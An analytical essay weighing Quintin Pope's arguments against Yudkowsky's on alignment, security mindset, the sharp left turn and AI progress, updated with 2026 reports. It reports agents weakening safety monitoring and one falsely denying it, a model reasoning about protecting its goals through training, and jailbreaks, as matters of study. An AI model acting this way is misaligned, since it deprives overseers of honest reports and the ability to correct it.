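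This is a sensible plan, but Pope has partly answered a different question. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that does the task and leaves the world intact. He didn't require it to want nothing else, so Pope's research assistant would qualify if it worked. The plan's safety depends on whether "avoid disrupting stuff" would still hold once the AI was inventing technology that no human has ever had. The training data has many examples of people being careful with ordinary tools but none of people being careful with nanotechnology. Bensinger likewise says that in truly new scientific work, nearly everything you want from the AI lies outside what it was trained on.

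A commenter on Pope's post said he narrowly agreed with Pope about the strawberry but took a very different attitude. He wrote that it would be "super cool" to decide in advance what an AI will try to do "WITH SURGICAL PRECISION", but that sadly he knew of no way to do it. He objected to Pope's apparent view that the idea was too silly to spend a minute on.

People seem to manage without precise values partly because no one person is powerful enough for their odder preferences to matter much to everyone else. Parents don't need to set a child's values precisely, but they also aren't raising a child who could take over the world. Developers can be less exact about an AI's values if they can limit what it is able to do or keep correcting it.

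### Does training fight back?

Yudkowsky believes that alignment calls for the security mindset he found missing in his critics. Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security carry over to machine learning. If you swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, it will still work almost as well, whereas a computer won't start if you swap its hard drive with its processor. Doubling a model's size without changing anything else usually works fine. Researchers can also record how a model's weights change when it learns a task, then add that change to another copy to give it the same skill.

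These are good reasons to distrust analogies, but robust performance isn't the same as robust values. This treatment might change a model's aims while leaving its abilities intact, and a test of its abilities wouldn't reveal the change.

Pope's more important argument is that a security engineer has an opponent and an alignment researcher usually doesn't. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it and concentrate on the other 1% until it stops almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't change to get around it. Pope thinks such a method would be very close to a full solution. Developers could train several models and have them check one another, or search for inputs on which they disagree.

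Pope's argument for convergence in mind space weakens the case for having models check one another. Cross-checking works best when models fail independently. If separate training runs produce nearly the same mind, the models will probably share faults and could agree on a wrong answer.

The meaning of the 99% also matters. If it is the share of training runs that produce a good AI, developers need a way to recognise a bad AI before they release it. If it is the share of situations in which an AI behaves well, the remaining 1% could be the situations in which it has a chance to seize power.

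### Inputs that break good values

In 2023, some users wrote adversarial inputs to get language models to break their rules. ChatGPT behaved well in most ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter. Pope doesn't think this shows bad values. He believes some combination of pain, hunger and exhaustion would make anyone act badly, however decent they are. People try to avoid such situations, and he thinks developers should aim to give AIs the same tendency. He thinks it is far easier to build an AI that avoids inputs that would corrupt it than one that no input could corrupt.

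Pope thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 already had a weak preference of this kind, because they said they didn't want users to trick them. They couldn't yet act on it, so their statements didn't show how they would act if they could. He also observed that ChatGPT didn't try to jailbreak itself by steering normal conversations towards situations where it could break its own rules.

Building on this, a sympathetic commenter on *My Objections* proposed giving an AI a good core of human values and the ability to recognise experiences that would erode them, and then making it more capable. The reply was that this amounted to "have an alignment strategy at all", because identifying the core and recognising the corrupting experiences were the whole problem.

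### "The call is coming from inside the house!"

Another commenter found Pope's treatment of security frustrating. He said computer security differs from ordinary software engineering in "whether the system is thinking back". In his view, Pope had written as though only malicious users were intelligent, when the AI itself is meant to be intelligent. He asked whether today's techniques, if they work because the AI isn't thinking about them, would keep working once it was.

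Pope agreed with much of this. He accepted that a misaligned AI would think about how to counter people, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He had already written in the post that a bad enough failure would create an adversary. But he argued that before such an AI exists, the mathematical laws that govern training are not an adversary, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage the work of preventing it. He concluded that researchers should focus on never creating a hostile AI, and pointed out that Yudkowsky wants this too.

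The commenter agreed that training itself isn't hostile. But he thought most choices of data and scoring formula would produce a misaligned AI, and that developers needed the security mindset to choose well. Pope thought developers had already made enormous progress in making these choices, mainly because large pretrained models come with sensible assumptions about what a limited set of examples is supposed to teach.

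Their disagreement is therefore about how easy it is to get a good AI the first time. Pope's sharp division between before and after is also hard to maintain in practice, because developers train a model in stages, and by the later ones it may be capable enough to understand what is happening to it. If its values have already gone wrong, the remaining training has to work on a model that can reason about how to respond to it.

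Some researchers expect gradient descent to produce a system with its own goals that complies with training in order to protect them. Pope rejects this possibility in a long footnote. He thinks these researchers rely too heavily on evolution and on unproven claims about what gradient descent favours, and that such a system would have few ways to influence its training. He asks whether a person's visual cortex could ever deceive the rest of the brain about wanting to predict what the eyes see. One commenter agreed that this would be strange, but thought it not so uncommon in the more abstract parts of the mind, since people hold on to harmful stories about themselves that seem to resist correction.

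### Reports from October 2026

In an October 2026 report, the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low that July. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. This gives little support to Pope's optimism, which depends on the training.

OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but said this might be benign over-persistence. Pope observed that ChatGPT didn't lead itself into trouble, but that can't safely be assumed of these agents, since nobody seems to have been trying to trick them. A developer that relies on monitoring has to care about agents that weaken it for any reason, even though two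 cases don't show a hidden plan.

In the report closest to Pope's footnote, the safety laboratory Apollo Research found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. This doesn't show that a model can successfully manipulate its training, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss.

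It is also close to what Pope hoped for, an AI that notices what might change its values and tries to keep the good ones. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. An AI that avoids corrupting inputs will be safer if its values are good, but if they are slightly wrong, it may also avoid its developers' attempts to correct them.

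## Whose account of how AI progresses has held up?

Pope wants developers to find and correct problems with an AI's values as they go. That will be much easier if AI abilities grow gradually, because the problems should then show up first in weaker systems. If abilities jump suddenly, the first AI with a serious problem may already be too strong to correct.

In the *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky expected the leap to come from some new advance, not from chatbots. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope was "a lot more bullish on the current paradigm". He described progress towards general AI as "fast, but smooth", and doubted that AIs would suddenly go from beating people at some tasks to beating them at every task. GPT-4 outscored most people on many difficult exams, yet it couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope expected this unevenness to last,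 and thought an AI could be dangerous while it was still worse than people at some things.

They also disagreed about where new abilities come from. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reprograms itself to handle something unfamiliar. Pope thought people already do roughly this when they read a book about a new subject or run an experiment. He pointed out that the transformer, the network design behind language models, can also learn to recognise images and process audio with almost no changes, so he expected new abilities to come mostly from more data and bigger models.

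### Go and list sorting

Yudkowsky used the board game Go to show how quickly AI can overtake people. A year after programs became competitive with professionals, they were beating the world champion. After another year DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without studying games played by people.

Pope asked why nobody makes the same argument about sorting lists. He thought DeepMind could probably train a general-purpose network to sort lists better than any human in about a second, and that we would learn nothing from that about when AI will surpass people at everything else. Ability at a single task often jumps, but average ability across many tasks rises much more smoothly.

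He also thought Go was an unusually easy case. A program can play any number of games and score each one exactly, so AlphaGo Zero didn't need human examples. DeepMind can't automatically generate a million scientific advances and score how useful each one is.

Later in 2023, Pope described the general method, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker picks out the better ones, and developers train the next model on those. They can repeat this as long as the checker can distinguish better work from worse. In most fields, the checker's scores eventually stop tracking real quality. Pope named board games and mathematical proofs as exceptions because reliable checkers are easy to build for both.

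### Learning while running

Yudkowsky added that people get smarter over their lives, but AlphaGo Zero had done all this without getting smarter as it ran. He implied that an AI that did get smarter as it ran could advance even faster. He later clarified to Pope that he meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it.

In the reply he added to his post, Pope calls this a design choice. Developers usually let a model attempt a large batch of problems, score the attempts and only then adjust its weights. DeepMind could have adjusted AlphaGo Zero's weights after every move, although it would have needed a second system to judge individual moves. OpenAI could have kept training GPT-4 on its users' conversations, but this would have cost more and let users feed it harmful data. Other researchers had already built AIs that learn continuously, and these weren't massively more efficient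 with data. Pope concluded that there was no large reserve of ability that one improvement could release.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought AI had obvious room for improvement. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat window to see whether the model had retained the information, which a person usually would.

AI still had this weakness in late 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, where the later levels build on experience from the earlier ones. The best of 17 systems cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores partly reflect general ability, since a stronger model might clear more levels without learning from the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tries to separate learning from general ability by hiding patterns in its tasks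 that a model could not know from its original training. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents that run a series of machine learning experiments do better on later experiments because of the earlier ones.

Pope said the field was "making steady progress" on continual learning, and these results make that look somewhat generous. But AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 even though the problem remained unsolved, so it was not the barrier Yudkowsky's remark implied. Nobody knows whether solving it now would produce a leap. Pope's evidence that it wouldn't came from systems much weaker than today's.

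### The sharp left turn

MIRI's Nate Soares had given a more general argument for a leap, which he called the sharp left turn. Evolution improved brains slowly for millions of years, and then humans transformed the planet in a tiny fraction of that time. Soares argued that training might likewise produce something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. He expected alignment methods to fail at the same time.

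Pope's prize-winning essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributes the human case to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. An animal also learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation.

Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, he estimates, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. In his view, brains had been improving smoothly, and human capabilities jumped when people began passing on more of what they learned.

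AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on this scale. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If the factor were ten, reusing all the computation from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

Pope argues that a developer could repeat what happened to humans only by building a learner inside the training process with goals that leave out human values, giving it about a billion times the resources of the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the fact that those cars explode.

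One reader later asked whether developers had begun to meet these conditions by training models to reason at great length before answering. Another replied that developers can still train on the contents of that reasoning, but evolution has no access to an animal's thoughts. The model also keeps what it has already learned about human values, whereas a newborn animal starts afresh. Both differences are real, but the first helps only if developers can understand the reasoning.

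Pope thought AIs might progress quickly by speeding up AI research, or by gathering their own training data to improve at something like bioengineering. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thought researchers could study both in existing systems.

Pope also listed eight alignment methods, including RLHF, alongside eleven recent technical advances. He expected none of the advances to ruin any of the methods, with the main exception of methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He was more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because repeated rounds of this could move them away from human values in ways that are hard to predict. In a later experiment, a preference for owls passed between models through lists of numbers, which suggests that he was right to worry.

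### Zvi Mowshowitz and Jan Kulveit reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as TheZvi, thought Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resembled the human route, in which people improve the training of other people and create better material for their children to learn from. He also expected any sufficiently large gain in ability, whatever its cause, to break every known alignment method, which he considered "a sharp enough left turn".

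Pope replied that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him. A sharp left turn requires alignment to fail along with the jump in ability, so an argument for fast progress doesn't show that one will happen. Pope also said that Soares's argument from evolution assumes the human leap would be likely if minds in general tend to leap, and unlikely if they don't. Pope thinks the loss of each generation's learning made the human leap almost certain either way. If so, the fact that it happened shouldn't change anyone's opinion about AI.

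Mowshowitz accepted some of Pope's corrections but still thought we would have less reason to worry if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years. Pope answered that such a world would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning systems improve.

This reasoning is valid if Pope has correctly explained human success, but Kulveit doubted his explanation. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in some brain regions respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit asked why evolution had not made more use of these channels if passing on more learning were so valuable.

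He suggested that culture might instead have begun when our ancestors happened to discover a particular trick. He imagined a fantasy world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a useful spell. Animals there could be good at copying one another but gain little from it until one of them found the string. An AI might make a similar discovery that nobody would predict.

A commenter objected that beavers inherit a dam but don't improve on its design, and that imitation doesn't convey why something works. This point defends much of Pope's account, because human culture clearly builds on itself, unlike beaver dams. But it doesn't explain what allowed this accumulation to start. Pope has shown that the human leap may have had a cause that AI training lacks, which is a weaker claim than the one in his title.

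### What happened in 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI progress has most resembled its progress in Go. In an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a full year. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which are often easy to check.

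Pope was right about which fields would move fastest, since he singled out proofs in 2023. But AI's contribution to mathematics went from modest to historic within months, which also supports Yudkowsky's use of Go as an example of sudden progress, and mathematics is far broader than a board game. Pope's list-sorting example makes such jumps sound less important than this one was.

Inventing new ways to train AI has proved harder. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that it had asked two models to match the gain from a recent human-invented training method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The result fits Pope's view that progress is uneven, though not quite his explanation for it. Researchers can score a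 training method by trying it out, but each trial costs far more than checking a proof, so the cost of checking may matter as much as its reliability.

The laboratories disagree about whether AI is speeding up their own research. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that its index of AI ability had risen steadily. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. None of this yet looks like the runaway acceleration Yudkowsky described.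 A speed-up would not refute Pope, however, because he had also named AI research as a possible route to fast progress.

The clearest jump came in computer security. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a real company's network. An all-or-nothing test can also make steady improvement look sudden.

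Pope would expect a jump like this on a single task, and it doesn't show that general ability jumped too. But an AI that can break into almost any network could do enormous harm even if it remained mediocre at everything else. Smooth average progress makes AI easier to forecast, but a dangerous ability could still appear without warning.

Pope's 2023 forecasts have mostly held up better than Yudkowsky's. Language models did not stall, and developers got much further by extending existing methods than Yudkowsky had hoped. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that developers have added so much reinforcement learning that these are no longer the systems he was discussing. Pope's forecast about alignment methods has held up less well. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, RLHF still improved a newer model's behaviour in conversation but left it misaligned on longer tasks.

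### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Pope argues that Yudkowsky's intuitions about machine learning have been poor. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked people who expected a neural network to think because it resembled a brain. He wrote that they might as well build a computer "in the form of a little person" and hope it would walk.

Several commenters thought Pope had misread the 2008 passage. They said Yudkowsky was attacking the inference that a network will work because it resembles the brain. That inference is a bad one, since a network also needs the right design and training. A critic found another old post in which Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons" and complained that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. Yudkowsky had also written that building a flying machine requires an understanding of lift. One commenter replied that the Montgolfier brothers could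 work from seeing fabric float over a fire. The defenders are right about the logic of the 2008 passage, but Yudkowsky plainly didn't expect neural networks to succeed as they have.

Pope's other example concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. While arguing with Paul Christiano that complicated ideas don't work on the first try, Yudkowsky assumed that GANs hadn't. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they did, in less than a day. One commenter counted this against Yudkowsky but had heard rumours that many others had tried similar ideas and failed. The error is small, but it concerns how hard machine learning is, and Yudkowsky asks people to trust his judgement on that subject.

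In April 2026 a LessWrong user reassessed "A List of Lethalities" and was much less impressed than before, while still agreeing with most of it. The reviewer thought four years of progress had fit Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected AIs to learn from many short tasks and to speed up science by working closely with people. Yudkowsky's arguments often depended on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which made them hard to test against any existing model.

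Commenters replied that Christiano had made mistakes too, including losing a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad. One argued that danger could stay near zero while ability rose steadily, then climb once a model could deceive its testers, even though the last gain in ability before that point might be no bigger than earlier ones. The reviewer also wrote in April that no sharp gain in ability had yet arrived, a claim that became harder to defend after later results in mathematics and security.

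Yudkowsky's comparison with a first rocket suggests that even if he has been wrong about some things, we shouldn't think doom less likely, because an engineer's mistake rarely makes the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

Pope replies that Yudkowsky is an outside commentator listing reasons the rocket will fail, not the engineer, so if some of those reasons are wrong, the rocket's chances improve. Pope can make sense of Yudkowsky's remark only if Yudkowsky started with almost no hope, perhaps one chance in a million, and the specific arguments raised it to one in 10,000.

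A commenter defended the analogy by saying that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident. That is a reason to start out pessimistic about a new technology, but Yudkowsky's case also rests on particular claims about AI. If one of them turns out to be wrong, he should normally become more hopeful.

If Yudkowsky overestimates how hard it is to get new ideas in machine learning to work, alignment may be easier than he thinks. But he also hoped that language models would stall, and by his own reasoning, their continued progress leaves researchers less time to solve alignment.
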